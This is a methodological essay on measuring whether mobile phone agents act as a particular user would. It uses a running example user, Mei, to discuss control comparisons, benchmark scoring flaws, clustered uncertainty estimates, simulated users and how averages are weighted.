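Some choices harm other people, and asking the user can't settle whether an agent should make them. Mei may regularly forward colleagues' private photos and defend this after careful thought, but neither her habit nor her considered answer reflects her colleagues' interests. An agent should not get credit for matching her on those steps. They belong in a separate test of whether it refuses or warns her, alongside tests in which a new instruction overrides an old habit. Choices that harm only the user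 leave more room for their own judgement, and an agent that blocked every lunch Mei couldn't quite afford would be frustrating to use.

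## Testing whether a match comes from knowing the user

A match raises IAR by the same amount whatever its cause. For example, an agent might tap the blue app on Mei's home screen, as she would have. It may have found in her history that she always orders lunch there. But it may also have picked the blue app because most people do, or it may have become better at operating phones and hit a button it used to miss.

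If IAR rises when the agent is given Mei's history, that doesn't establish that the agent is using her preferences. Her recordings show which app she prefers, but they also show where the search bar is and how checkout works, which the agent could learn from a recording of almost anyone ordering lunch.

### Four comparisons

Researchers can separate these explanations by scoring the same choice steps in four ways:

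1. No history: the agent has only the request, the screen and its own previous actions.
2. Mei's history: the agent also gets recordings of her past choices.
3. Another user's history: the agent gets recordings of the same kind and length from someone else, presented as if they were Mei's.
4. The most popular choice: this doesn't need an agent. A program finds what most other users chose at each step, leaving Mei out of the count, and checks how often she chose the same.

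Suppose two agents go through 100 choice steps from Mei's recordings, and the most popular choice matches hers at 55 of them.

| | Agent A: acceptable | Agent A: Mei's own | Agent B: acceptable | Agent B: Mei's own |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No history | 70 | 35 | 85 | 45 |
| Mei's history | 85 | 60 | 85 | 47 |
| Another user's history | 85 | 44 | 85 | 31 |

Agent A picks the same action as Mei at 25 more steps with her history than with none. Another user's history adds nine matches, so A could have learned that much from almost anyone's recordings. The remaining 16 depend on the history being Mei's. Either history raises A's acceptable actions from 70 to 85, which suggests that both are equally useful for learning to operate the apps.

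Agent B also matches Mei at 16 more steps with her history than with the other user's. But it matches her at only two more steps with her history than with no history. B loses the other 14 matches when it follows the other user's history. For example, B might tap the wallet, as Mei would, when it has no history, but tap the credit card after seeing the other user pay by card. Someone who ran only the swap would conclude that both agents had learned the same amount about Mei.

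A program that always picks the most popular choice matches Mei at more steps than either agent does without any history, and at more steps than B does even with Mei's history. With Mei's history, A beats the program by five steps. This comparison is slightly unfair to A, because the program always picks a valid option, while A takes no acceptable action at 15 steps. If the program matches Mei at 47 of the 85 steps that A handled acceptably, A is ahead by 13 on those steps.

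To find the most popular choice, researchers need several people's choices on the same screen, which recordings from separate phones rarely provide. They also need enough people for some of them to agree. Only four of MobileIAR's annotators worked in English, so leaving one out leaves three, who may all choose differently.

Other work on language models already uses some of these comparisons. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026), for example, includes tests with no user identity, a matching one and a mismatched one. Among the mobile benchmarks, Ning and colleagues vary how much history an agent receives, but they have only one invented user, so they can't swap in another user's history.

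### Choosing the other user

The result of a swap depends heavily on whose history replaces Mei's. *Not Your Diary, Just Your Topic* (Romanova, Kiselev and colleagues, 2026) studied this with a language model that sorts news articles into 15 categories, using six earlier articles from the same user's history.

| History given to the model | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| The user's own | 79.4% |
| Assembled from other users' articles in the same categories | 78.4% |
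| None, in a model trained without histories | 77.1% |
| A similar user's | 75.8% |
| None, in a model trained with histories | 74.5% |
| A random user's | 69.2% |

The model scores 10.1 points higher with the user's own history than with a random user's, but only 2.3 points higher than a model trained without histories. Most of the 10.1-point gap therefore comes from the wrong history lowering the score, as with Agent B, so the gap is weaker evidence of personalization than it looks.

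Much of that harm occurs because a random user's articles are usually about a different subject. When Romanova and colleagues gave the model only the categories of the six articles, without any text, the difference between the user's own history and a random user's was still 86% as large. When they replaced the random user's history with a similar user's, the advantage of the user's own history fell to 3.6 points. In another test, on users absent from the training data, the advantage was 0.65 points, with an uncertainty range from −1.1 to 2.2, so there may have been none.

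Swapping user histories on phones could easily go wrong in the same way, although sorting news is very different from ordering lunch and six articles make a short history. If the other user mostly watches videos, the agent loses every example of how to order food, and its IAR may fall for that reason alone. The replacement history should come from someone who has made similar requests in the same apps.

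The other user can also be too similar to Mei. If both order mild noodles in the blue app and pay from a wallet, the swap changes almost nothing, and even an agent that had learned Mei's tastes perfectly would show no advantage. This may partly explain the small differences in the news test, since the categories a user favours are arguably part of what distinguishes that user. Romanova and colleagues accept that their assembled histories can't separate a user's identity from preferences that users share.

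*Less Is Personal* (Liu, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) sensibly matches records from different users only on what is known before the user acts, such as the kind of task, the context and the time. For Mei, this means looking for someone who asked for lunch in similar circumstances, whatever that person then ordered.

They also have a way to stop harm from a wrong history from counting as knowledge of the user. For each record in a history, they calculate:

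User-specific value = gain from the user's own record − average gain from matched records of other users

The gain is how much more probable the correct answer becomes when the model is given the record, with any loss counted as zero. Under the same rule, Agent A scores 25 − 9 = 16 steps for the whole histories in Mei's example. Agent B scores 2 − 0 = 2, because the 14 steps it loses with the other user's history no longer raise its score.

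The news test also shows that removing the history at test time can overstate its value. Without a history, a model trained with histories scored 74.5%, while a model trained without them scored 77.1%. Using the lower score as the baseline made the user's own history appear to add 4.8 points instead of 2.3. For an agent trained with histories, the fair comparison is a second agent trained the same way but without them.

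A rule that always predicts the user's own most frequent choice is also a useful comparison. In the news test, this rule was right 67.5% of the time, compared with 47.6% for always choosing the most common category overall. If Mei nearly always uses the blue app, a program that remembers only that could match her very often, and an agent that reads her whole history should do better.

### FingerTip's comparison with other users

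Yang and colleagues built a comparison with other users into FingerTip 20K's score. The comparison is based on their finding that action sequences for similar requests differ more across age groups than within them. They measured this with Levenshtein similarity, which depends on how many characters one must insert, delete or replace to turn one text into another.

The finding may partly reflect differences between the tasks, since the requests being compared were similar but not identical. Two thirds of the participants were students and the average age was about 26, so the older groups probably had fewer records to match against. The closest request from a different age group may therefore have been a worse match, and different requests lead to different taps.

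To score an agent, they give it a user's profile and the actions that user took for a similar request in the past. The agent then carries out a new request on a real phone. They divide two similarities:

Score = similarity to this user's actions / similarity to the actions of someone in a different age group

A score above 1 means that the agent's actions were closer to this user's. People separately checked whether each agent had finished the task.

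| Agent | Tasks finished | Score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 5.5% | 0.98 |
| AppAgent | 11.0% | 1.12 |
| CogAgent-9B | 18.0% | 0.92 |
| Aguvis-7B | 20.5% | 1.02 |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 38.5% | 1.06 |
| Qwen-2.5-VL-7B | 1.5% | 0.95 |
| Qwen-2.5-VL-7B trained on 1,000 FingerTip records | 12.5% | 1.26 |
| Qwen-2.5-VL-7B trained on 16,000 FingerTip records | 15.5% | 1.42 |

The eleven agents without FingerTip training scored between 0.92 and 1.12. Training on the full set of records raised Qwen-2.5-VL-7B to 1.42, but it finished only 31 of the 200 tasks, compared with 77 for UI-TARS-1.5-7B. The score includes failed tasks, so an agent can get credit for acting much as Mei would when ordering lunch, even if it never places the order. These agents are from 2025, and we can infer little about current agents from their completion rates.

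All the agents received the user's past actions, so the rise from 0.95 to 1.42 shows the effect of training. The model may have learned to follow the example it was given. It may also have learned how FingerTip's mostly young participants use their phones, which would raise its similarity to most of them even if it used nothing specific to the individual.

In another test, they removed three users from the training data, and the retrained model scored 1.29 on those users, the same as on the original test set. That score therefore can't have depended on memorizing these three people, but either explanation could still be right. Giving the model another user's past actions would help decide between them. It is also unclear where the test tasks came from. The three users supplied 126 tasks, supposedly drawn from the original test set in proportion to each user's records. But with a limit of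 12 uploads a day for a month, three users could account for only about 5% of the data, or around 50 tasks even in the larger, 1,000-task test set.

### Problems with a ratio of text similarities

A ratio doesn't show how similar the actions were. If an agent's sequence is 30% similar to Mei's and 20% similar to the other user's, its score is 1.5. An agent with similarities of 90% and 75% scores only 1.2, although it did far more of what Mei would have done. Ratios also become unstable when the denominator is small. If four tasks score 1 and a fifth scores 0.20 / 0.05 = 4, the average is 1.6.

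The two halves of the ratio also compare the agent's actions with sequences from different tasks. Mei's sequence is for the request the agent is carrying out, while the other user's is only for the most similar request available. If Mei asked for beef noodles and the other user had ordered dumplings, an agent that types "beef noodles" becomes more similar to Mei just by following the instruction. An agent that ignored her preferences could therefore score above 1, which makes UI-TARS-1.5-7B's 1.06 seem even weaker as evidence of personalization. Some of the trained model's 1.42 may also come from doing the requested task more accurately.

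Comparing actions as text creates further problems. FingerTip's action format includes screen coordinates and the button's label. Suppose Mei taps her wallet at (540, 1210). On a phone with a higher-resolution screen, the same button might be at (720, 1613), so the same choice produces different text. Tapping the credit card just below the wallet, at (540, 1340), changes only two digits and the label. A long search phrase can therefore affect the score more than paying with the wrong card. An agent could also raise its score by copying coordinates from the user's past actions, whether or not it taps the right button.

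It would be better to convert each action into the option it selects and then subtract the similarities instead of dividing them. The other user's sequence should come from the same request, or at least from one with the same app and item.

Some evidence suggests that the score captures something users care about. Yang and colleagues asked the people the 200 test tasks came from to rate four models' action sequences from one to five for how well each sequence matched their habits, whether or not the task succeeded.

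| Model | Average user rating | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-VL-7B | 2.42 | 0.95 |
| GPT-4.1 | 2.55 | 0.98 |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 2.72 | 1.06 |
| Qwen-2.5-VL-7B with FingerTip training | 3.35 | 1.21 |

Users' ratings rise with the similarity score. The ratings also reflect more than competence, since users rated the trained model above UI-TARS-1.5-7B even though it finished far fewer tasks. But the researchers gave each user their own recorded sequence alongside the four from the models. Users may have rated how closely each model's sequence resembled the recording, which would make agreement with a similarity score less surprising.

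### How IFRAgent uses demonstrations

FingerTip's agents receive a past action sequence and have to work out for themselves what it reveals about the user. IFRAgent, the method that Wu and colleagues introduced along with MobileIAR, does some of this work beforehand. It has two phases. The first processes a user's demonstrations, which are past requests with screenshots of how the user carried them out:

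1. A model reads each demonstration and writes a standard operating procedure, which is a list of the steps needed to carry out the request.
2. The system stores the procedure with an embedding of the request, so that it can find similar requests later.
3. Another model updates a description of the user's habits after each demonstration.

The second phase begins when the user makes a new request:

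4. The system looks for the most similar request among that user's demonstrations. If the similarity is above a set threshold, it retrieves the procedure.
5. A small model writes a procedure for the new request, using the retrieved one as an example.
6. Another small model rewrites both the request and the new procedure to fit the user's habits.
7. The mobile-use agent receives the rewritten request, the rewritten procedure and the current screen, and chooses an action.

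For Mei, the system might retrieve the procedure for an earlier dinner order. It could then turn "order me lunch" into "order mild beef noodles from the noodle shop in the blue app and pay from the wallet", followed by the steps. Only the rewriting model is trained for this, on vague requests that users had rewritten to fit their own preferences, so the agent needs no retraining.

This design leaves the agent with much less to infer about Mei. Once the request names the noodle shop, an agent can choose as she would just by following instructions. Rewriting the request this way also makes the task easier to carry out, so SR and IAR should both rise.

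Across the ten agents in the current version of the study, IFRAgent raises SR by 8.26 points and IAR by 9.88 points on average, so the gap between the two scores narrows by only 1.62 points. The other 8.26 points of the IAR gain could still come partly from knowing the user, because an agent that used to fail at a choice step and now takes the user's own action adds equally to both scores. But IFRAgent could also produce averages like these mainly by helping agents operate the apps.

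An ablation, which removes parts of a system to see what each contributes, gives similar evidence for one model. Wu and colleagues found that the procedures alone improved Qwen2.5-VL-7B's scores, and that rewriting them for the user improved every score further. Rewriting the request for the user, without a procedure, helped only slightly. This model gained the most from IFRAgent and was very weak without it, so it probably needed help with operating the phone before preferences could make much difference. The result may not hold for a stronger agent. The 72-billion-parameter version gained less on SR but still improved noticeably on IAR, which would fit with a capable agent mainly lacking information about the user.

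### What anyone's demonstrations can teach

*LearnAct* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) shows how much demonstrations can help an agent even when the goal isn't to match a particular user. The system uses a model to turn each recorded demonstration into written steps, such as clicking the search box on the search page to enter keywords, and to note facts that may matter later, such as a price. It then retrieves the demonstration whose request is most similar to the current one, and the agent uses it as an example.

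With one demonstration, Gemini-1.5-Pro's offline accuracy rose from 19.3% to 51.7%, and from 14.1% to 69.4% in the travel app CityMapper. Some of this gain could come from imitating the annotators' habits, because offline tests compare the agent's actions with recorded ones. Live tests don't have that problem, and in them UI-TARS-7B-SFT's task success rate rose from 18.1% to 32.8%. Neither test has labels for a particular user's choices, so the live improvement is evidence of greater competence. A comparison of results with and without Mei's history would also include this kind of gain in competence.

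Wu and colleagues compared IFRAgent with an imitation of LearnAct that retrieved one of the user's own demonstrations and gave the agent its procedure, without the description of habits or the rewriting. The August 2025 version of their study has these percentages:

| Agent | No history: SR | No history: IAR | Procedure only: SR | Procedure only: IAR | IFRAgent: SR | IFRAgent: IAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
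| OS-Atlas-7B-Pro | 42.26 | 36.11 | 50.08 | 43.72 | 50.40 | 45.87 |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 43.53 | 36.88 | 41.32 | 37.17 | 46.67 | 43.41 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 16.17 | 15.31 | 22.64 | 21.11 | 34.83 | 32.37 |
| GPT-4o | 36.46 | 31.57 | 43.37 | 39.29 | 42.57 | 39.00 |

For OS-Atlas-7B-Pro, the procedure alone provides nearly all of the SR gain and most of the IAR gain. UI-TARS-1.5-7B improves much on either metric only with the full method. GPT-4o does slightly better with the procedure alone than with the full method, which Wu and colleagues attribute to its ability to work out the user's preferences from the procedure. This explanation is plausible because a procedure that begins with opening the blue app already reveals a preference.

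The comparison may be unfair to the procedure-only agents. The paper reports that all the requests were made vaguer for this test, but the success rates for no history and for IFRAgent equal the main results for the four English-speaking and five Chinese-speaking users combined. Unless the main test also used the vaguer requests, only the procedure-only agents had to deal with them. Also, both methods used the user's own demonstrations, so the table compares two ways of using the user's history and can't show whether another user's history would have worked as well.

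### Separating competence from alignment

The clearest sign that IFRAgent does more than improve competence comes from UI-TARS-1.5-7B with English-speaking users. In the current version of the study:

| | SR | IAR | IAR / SR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without IFRAgent | 41.18 | 34.17 | 83% |
| With IFRAgent | 44.76 | 43.56 | 97% |

If the lists are complete, the last column is the share of the agent's acceptable actions that were also the user's. If this share had stayed at 83%, the higher SR would have raised IAR to about 37.1, a gain of 3.0 points. The other 6.4 points come from the agent choosing the user's action more often when its action was acceptable.

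The gap between SR and IAR fell from 7.01 to 1.20 points, which suggests better alignment. That gap comes entirely from choice steps, so the agent's behaviour at those steps must have changed.

IFRAgent could still have made the agent worse at choice steps. Suppose it helped the agent get an extra 9.39% of all steps right, all of them steps with only one acceptable action, but made it fail at another 5.81% where it used to take an acceptable alternative. SR would rise by 3.58 points and IAR by 9.39, as in the table, without the agent following the user at any more choice steps. This is unlikely, but separate counts for choice steps would rule it out.

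The 97% would also be too high if the lists leave out some of the user's own actions, such as tapping Mei's reorder icon, because matching those actions raises IAR but not SR.

Wu and colleagues found a similar pattern in their adapted OS-Kairos recordings (August 2025 version), where the user's action was on the list by definition. With IFRAgent, UI-TARS-1.5-7B's IAR rose from 53.24 to 58.80 while its SR fell slightly, from 61.49 to 60.75, so better overall competence can't explain the IAR gain. Qwen2.5-VL-7B improved far more, from 24.27 to 51.64 on SR and from 23.64 to 50.31 on IAR, but its ratio of IAR to SR stayed at 97%. Its much larger IAR gain is therefore weaker evidence that it learned to follow the user.

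Even a real change at choice steps doesn't show that the agent learned this user's preferences. Demonstrations from several people could teach it that most customers tap the first restaurant or pay with the preselected method. It would then match many users more often, which would raise its ratio. Wu and colleagues did not test IFRAgent with another user's history or compare it with always picking the most popular choice, so their results don't rule this out.

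IFRAgent suits this test because it stores habits and procedures separately. Researchers could keep Mei's procedures and swap in another user's habits, then do the reverse. If swapping the habits lowered IAR at choice steps but left SR unchanged, the habits would be giving the agent information about Mei. The procedures may also contain preferences, so researchers would still need to swap both.

In MobileIAR, the replacement history has to come from a different human annotator. Two virtual users may share the same annotator's choices, so swapping their histories could leave IAR unchanged even if the agent had learned those choices perfectly.

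## Choosing the users and the tasks

MobileIAR's test recordings contain thousands of steps, but nine people made all the choices in them. An agent's score on those steps is good evidence of how well it follows these nine people, but much weaker evidence of how well it would follow other users. Recording more steps from the same people would barely improve the evidence about other users, which depends on how many users a benchmark covers and how much they differ.

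### Who the benchmarks cover

| Benchmark | Users | Who they are |
|---|---|---|
| MobileIAR | 9 | Four annotators working in English and five in Chinese |
| FingerTip 20K | 95 | People in mainland China aged 18 to 60, with an average age of 25.9 |
| AndroidIntent | 91 | A subset of FingerTip's 95 |
| KnowU-Bench | 4 | Invented: a researcher, a developer, a student and a grandmother |
| iPrefBench | 1 | Invented: Jordan Avery, whose history has 3,051 events |

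FingerTip has the largest sample, with 54 men and 41 women, but two thirds of them are students. They mainly use Chinese apps, and Yang and colleagues acknowledge that people in other regions may use their phones differently. A margin of error calculated from this sample applies only to people like these users. AndroidIntent reuses FingerTip's users, so it has the same limits, and a result that appears in both datasets has not been independently replicated.

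KnowU-Bench gives some idea of how much the choice of user matters. Chen and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4.6's average score stayed between 71.7% and 79.4% for all four roles, while Seed 2.0 Pro scored 71.3% for the researcher and only 48.5% for the grandmother. On average, the tested models scored lowest for the grandmother. This doesn't show that agents serve older people badly, because she is a single invented person. Her tasks may also have been harder, since each personalized task covers between one and four of the roles. Comparing the roles only on tasks that all four share would remove this difference in tasks.

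With a single user, researchers can build a much more detailed history. Jordan's covers 26 apps, and about a quarter of the tasks require the agent to apply a preference from one app in another. The best agent's success rate was 47.7%, but researchers can't tell from this benchmark how different the rate would be for another user. Ning and colleagues also revised the history wherever evidence for a preference was weak or mixed, until it supported a clear answer. This makes the scoring fairer, but it probably makes Jordan more consistent than most people.

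### What 630 requests from nine people are worth

Suppose Mei were one of MobileIAR's nine annotators and always used the blue app. An agent that always opens the green one would get the app wrong in all ten of her food requests, and the last nine failures would add almost nothing to the first. Statisticians measure this kind of repetition with the design effect:

Design effect = 1 + (*m* − 1) × *ρ*

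Here *m* is the number of requests per user and *ρ* is the correlation between the results of two requests from the same user. If *ρ* is 0, every request counts in full. If it is 1, all of a user's requests have the same result, so each user counts only once.

MobileIAR's original test set has 70 requests from each of nine users. With a correlation of 0.05:

1 + 69 × 0.05 = 4.45

630 / 4.45 ≈ 142

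The 630 requests therefore give about as much information as 142 independent ones. The figure of 142 depends heavily on the 0.05, which is an assumption. The table below counts each request as a match or a miss and assumes an overall match rate of 40%. The second column is the standard deviation of the match rate across users, so about two thirds of users would be within that distance of the average.

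| Correlation | Spread between users | Design effect | Independent requests | 95% margin of error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 points | 1 | 630 | ±3.8 points |
| 0.01 | 5 points | 1.69 | 373 | ±5.0 points |
| 0.05 | 11 points | 4.45 | 142 | ±8.1 points |
| 0.10 | 15 points | 7.90 | 80 | ±10.8 points |
| 0.20 | 22 points | 14.80 | 43 | ±14.7 points |

The correlation varies widely across other AI tests. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, estimated it at about 0.74 for maths problems made from the same template, but only about 0.04 for programming tasks from the same software project. It also depends on the agent, and was between 0.007 and 0.073 for most of the programming agents. One person's requests range from ordering food to playing music, so they are probably more like the programming tasks. But the correlation could be much higher at choice steps alone,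 because a person may choose the same delivery app every time.

With a within-person correlation of 0.05, even an unlimited number of requests from the same nine people would provide only as much information as 9 / 0.05 = 180 independent requests.

Recruiting more people works better, even with the same number of recordings. If Wu and colleagues had kept the five demonstrations per area but recorded four test requests instead of ten, the same 945 recordings would have covered 15 people instead of nine. The 420 test requests would have been equivalent to about 179 independent ones instead of 142, with a third fewer to label. Recruiting and training six more people would have added some cost.

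Small groups also make comparisons between types of user unreliable. Wu and colleagues report that agents generally do better for Chinese-speaking users, and suggest this is because Chinese apps have more standardized designs. UI-TARS-1.5-7B's IAR, for example, is about five points higher for these users in the August 2025 version of the study and about six in the current one. But if the agent's match rate varies between users by 11 points, as in the table's middle row, a comparison of four people with five has a margin of error of about 14 points. The explanation could be right, but the difference could also come from who happened to take part.

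### Resampling by user

Researchers don't have to assume a correlation if they have results for each user. They can estimate the uncertainty with a bootstrap, which repeatedly draws new samples from the data. The bootstrap has to draw whole users:

1. Draw nine users at random from the nine, returning each one before the next draw. Some users will appear several times and others not at all.
2. Include all the requests from each drawn user and compute the score.
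3. Repeat this thousands of times. The range that holds the middle 95% of the scores is the interval to report.

Resampling individual steps or requests would treat them as independent and make the confidence interval too narrow. The software library *evalci* (2026) includes a bootstrap that resamples whole groups. Clustered standard errors also account for grouping, but use a formula instead of resampling. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) describes them as a sliding scale between counting every item separately and counting each group once.

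Researchers should compare an agent with and without users' histories by resampling the per-user differences in match rate. If adding history changes nine users' match rates by 25, 12, 9, 6, 4, 3, 1, −2 and −4 points, the average gain is 6 points, with a bootstrap interval from roughly 1 to 12. Without the first user, the average would be only 3.6.

Even this interval is too narrow, because nine users are too few to estimate reliably how much users vary. The standard small-sample formula gives about −1 to 13 points, which includes zero. Qiu measured this effect with 100 maths problems from ten templates. Intervals from resampling templates should have contained the true score 95% of the time but did so only 85% of the time. For 40 programming tasks from two projects, the figure was 53%.

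Qiu got better results by estimating the correlation from separate data and using it to widen the ordinary interval. This raised the figure for the maths problems to 93%. FingerTip's 95 users could supply a similar estimate for phone agents, although a correlation measured for one agent may not fit another. Another option is a Bayesian model that gives each group its own success rate. In simulations in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025), this was the only method tested that gave accurate intervals for grouped questions at every sample size.

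### What MobileIAR's virtual users add

The 31 virtual users bring MobileIAR's total to 40, but they reuse the nine annotators' trajectories with new wording. A virtual user might order lunch like Mei, shop like one annotator and choose music like another.

Virtual users are useful for testing whether an agent can handle new combinations of habits and new wordings. For example, an agent may have learned that people who order mild food also sort products by price. A virtual user with only one of these habits would expose the mistake.

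The larger dataset adds few independent choices because all its choices still come from nine people. If the virtual users have the same share of test requests as the annotators, it has about 2,800 test requests. Treating its 40 users as 40 people would make these equivalent to 2,800 / 4.45 ≈ 629 independent requests, but the limit of 180 still applies.

The matching could even reduce variety. Suppose 16 of the 31 virtual users got their food orders from Mei, and the other 15 were spread evenly over the other eight annotators. Mei's choices would then account for 17 of the 40 users, including Mei herself. The food requests would be about as varied as if 4.5 people were equally represented, compared with nine before the expansion. Publishing how often each annotator's choices appear in each area would show whether this happened.

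The three reviewers' average rating of 4.3 out of 5 doesn't rule out this problem, because they judged 15 virtual users one at a time. Each user could seem realistic even if far too many of them ordered noodles.

Researchers should group MobileIAR trajectories by the annotator who originally recorded them, both when resampling and when splitting the data for training and testing. Otherwise, a rewritten copy of a test trajectory could end up in the training set. Qiu made a similar mistake at first by separating maths templates without noticing that many came from the same original questions. Correcting it left the main result unchanged but weakened another.

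### Whether language models reproduce people's variety

A language model could also invent the choices themselves, which would remove the limit of nine people. This would help only if the invented users differed as much as real people do, and recent studies suggest they usually don't.

In the largest test, *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) gave a language model each participant's answers to more than 500 questions and had it predict that person's answers in 19 new studies. They compared these predictions with those the model made when given less information or none.

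| Information about the person | Accuracy | Correlation with people's answers |
|---|---|---|
| Answers to more than 500 questions | 0.748 | 0.20 |
| 14 demographic details | 0.746 | 0.15 |
| None | 0.734 | 0.08 |
| Random answers, without a model | 0.629 | 0.00 |

Accuracy here gives partial credit for close answers, so even random answers do fairly well. The correlation is more relevant to personalization because it measures how well the model predicts which people will give higher or lower answers than others. The full set of answers improved the correlation, but it remained low. The simulated people's answers also varied less than those of the real people.

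Simulating more people would not solve this. The simulated averages differed from the real ones by about 0.35 standard deviations, and Peng and colleagues calculate that asking only ten real people would be about as inaccurate.

*LLM-Based Social Simulations Require a Boundary* (2025) says that models tend to act like an "average persona". In its example, a model reproduced the numbers people chose most often (33, 50 and 66) but chose other numbers much less often than people did. Many successful simulations don't test for this tendency. According to *A comparison of human and LLM-simulated participants in a writing style task* (2026), most earlier studies tried to reproduce general rather than individual behaviour.

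Studies of online shopping are closer to phone use than surveys are. *Can LLM Agents Simulate Multi-Turn Human Behavior?* (2025) used 31,865 shopping sessions from 3,526 people. Standard language models could not accurately predict a shopper's next action, while models trained on such sessions did much better. In *Customer-R1* (2025), giving a trained model the right description of the shopper improved its predictions, and shuffling the descriptions made them worse. So models can learn to use personal information, but they need records of real people to do it. Even so, better predictions don't guarantee enough variety between users, since a model can often be right by predicting the most common action for everyone.

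Too little variety among simulated users would favour agents that ignore the user. For example, an agent that always opens the blue app might match 90% of simulated users but only 60% of real people.

Studies therefore still need real participants, and researchers should recruit a varied group as well as a large one. *Lost in Simulation* (2026), which finds that simulated users are unreliable substitutes for people in agent tests, is a good model for recruitment. It recruited about 40 people for each combination of age group and dialect or country, in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria.

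### Everyday tasks or deliberate contrasts

The choice of tasks can change a score as much as the choice of users. Suppose Mei orders lunch 30 times a month and books one flight, and an agent gets every lunch right and every flight wrong. The agent will score about 97% on a benchmark that samples her requests by frequency, but 50% on one that includes one request of each kind.

FingerTip is closest to sampling by frequency, because its users recorded what they wanted to do that day. Sampling by frequency is better for estimating how often an agent would disappoint someone in daily life. However, a random sample of 70 of Mei's requests would include only about two for flights, too few to evaluate how the agent handles them.

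MobileIAR covers seven areas equally, and its annotators were encouraged to show their preferences. For iPrefBench, experts removed duplicate tasks and selected the rest to cover as many preferences and apps as possible. Tasks chosen this way are efficient for comparing agents because fewer of them test steps without a meaningful choice. But an agent that fails 50% of these tasks wouldn't necessarily get half of someone's everyday requests wrong.

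A benchmark can serve both purposes if it oversamples rare tasks and records how often each kind of task occurs in daily life. Researchers can then report results for each kind separately or weight them by frequency.

### Rare preferences and new users

A preference can be strong even if it rarely comes up. AndroidIntent tends to leave out such preferences because Lyu and colleagues selected candidates partly by their average similarity to the ten closest past requests. Suppose Mei has twice ordered a nut-free cake for a colleague's birthday, and a new cake order has a similarity of 0.9 to both but only 0.4 to the next eight requests. The average is 0.5, so the filter would probably exclude the cake order as a one-off but keep her frequent noodle orders. This is reasonable because an agent can't infer a preference without evidence, but getting the cake wrong could be far worse than getting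 the noodles wrong. Researchers could ask users to name a few rare preferences they care about and add test requests for those.

New users present a similar problem, because an agent has little or no history to learn from. Yang and colleagues left three people out of FingerTip's training data, but the model still received their past actions, so they were not new users in this sense.

A related test in FingerTip does remove the history. GPT-4.1 had to work out what a user wanted to do from the first three screenshots. It succeeded 4.3% of the time with no past requests, 9.9% with 20 of them, and 13.8% with a summary of the most relevant ones from the user's whole record. This test measures how well a model predicts the task, not how well it chooses a way to do it.

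Ning and colleagues tested the choices by varying how much of Jordan's history Qwen3.8-27B saw. With no history, the model was right about 35% of the details that the history could reveal. With the 50 most relevant events, it was right about 63%, and the full history did not improve on that. The 35% is a useful baseline for how much a model can get right through common choices and luck. But the 50 events came from a search of the complete history, whereas a new user's first 50 events might include only one or two lunches.

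To measure how soon an agent becomes useful to a new user, researchers could cut each user's history by date and score the agent on the same requests after one day, one week and one month of records. Two agents that score the same with a full history could differ greatly with only the first week of records.

### Testing on later dates

Test requests should come after the history the agent sees, as they would in normal use. Yang and colleagues say they took FingerTip's training records from the first 60% of each user's data by date, and its test records from the last 20%. But the training set has 16,000 of the 21,437 records, or about 75%, so some must come from later than described. The test would still be sound if those records came from before the last 20%. Publishing the dates of the records in each set would show whether they did.

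Each user recorded for only a month, so the last 20% covers roughly six days. This is long enough to test whether an agent can follow a user's recent habits, but not whether it notices when someone changes jobs, moves house or starts a diet.

An invented history can include changes in behaviour. In ten of iPrefBench's 130 tasks, Jordan's recent behaviour departs from an older pattern, such as choosing aisle seats after mostly choosing window seats. The agents got fewer of the user's details right on these tasks than on the whole benchmark, but how well they carried out operations didn't drop comparably. Another 11 tasks have instructions that contradict Jordan's habits, and in 13 the preferred option is unavailable. Each group is so small that a single task changes an agent's success rate on it by eight to ten percentage points. The tasks in these groups also differ from those in the rest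 of the benchmark, so running each task with and without the change would give a clearer result.

For real users such as Mei, researchers could freeze the history the agent uses and test it one week, one month and six months later. If the agent matches Mei less often as time passes, her preferences may have changed, or she may be choosing less consistently from day to day. Researchers could help distinguish these explanations by having her repeat some choices within a few days at each stage. If her repeated choices match each other as often as before but differ from her old ones, her preferences have probably changed, and the agent needs newer records.

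## Weighting steps, users and mistakes

Every average involves a decision about what matters, even a plain one in which nobody has chosen any weights. Suppose user A's recordings contain 90 steps and user B's contain 10, and two agents match the users' own actions this often:

| | A's 90 steps | B's 10 steps | Pooled over steps | Averaged over users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent X | 81 (90%) | 2 (20%) | 83% | 55% |
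| Agent Y | 63 (70%) | 8 (80%) | 71% | 75% |

X leads by 12 points if all the steps go into one pool. Y leads by 20 points if each user counts equally.

### Averaging over steps or over users

The pooled average is the chance that the agent matches its user at a randomly chosen recorded step. A company can use it to estimate how many corrections its users will make in total, if the recordings reflect how much each person uses the agent. The per-user average is the match rate that a randomly chosen user can expect, so it is more useful to someone deciding whether to install the agent.

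Medical researchers face the same choice when they assign whole hospitals or schools to a treatment. Kahan, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Estimands in cluster-randomized trials*, advise choosing the question before the method of analysis. If a hospital programme is meant to prevent deaths, the average over patients matters most. If it is meant to change how doctors prescribe antibiotics, the average over doctors may also matter.

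The two averages differ only if the agent's performance is related to how many steps a user contributes. This is likely with phone agents, because a user who records a lot supplies both more test steps and more history for the agent to learn from. The agent may then do best for the users who have the most weight in the pooled average.

The number of steps can also depend on things that don't matter. If A scrolls to find a restaurant and B searches for it, A's lunch tasks take more steps and count for more in the pool. Averaging in stages avoids this, first within each task, then over each user's tasks, then over users. Ning and colleagues average over tasks in iPrefBench, so a booking with five user-specific details counts as much as one with a single detail.

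Some statistical methods set weights implicitly. Kahan and colleagues warn that mixed-effects models, a common way to handle correlated results from the same group, weight each group according to its size and that correlation. For A and B, a within-user correlation of 0.01 would give B about 16% of the weight, and X would lead 79% to 72%. A correlation of 0.05 would give B about 29%, and Y would lead 73% to 69%. A researcher who used such a model only to get better error bars could change the winner by accident.

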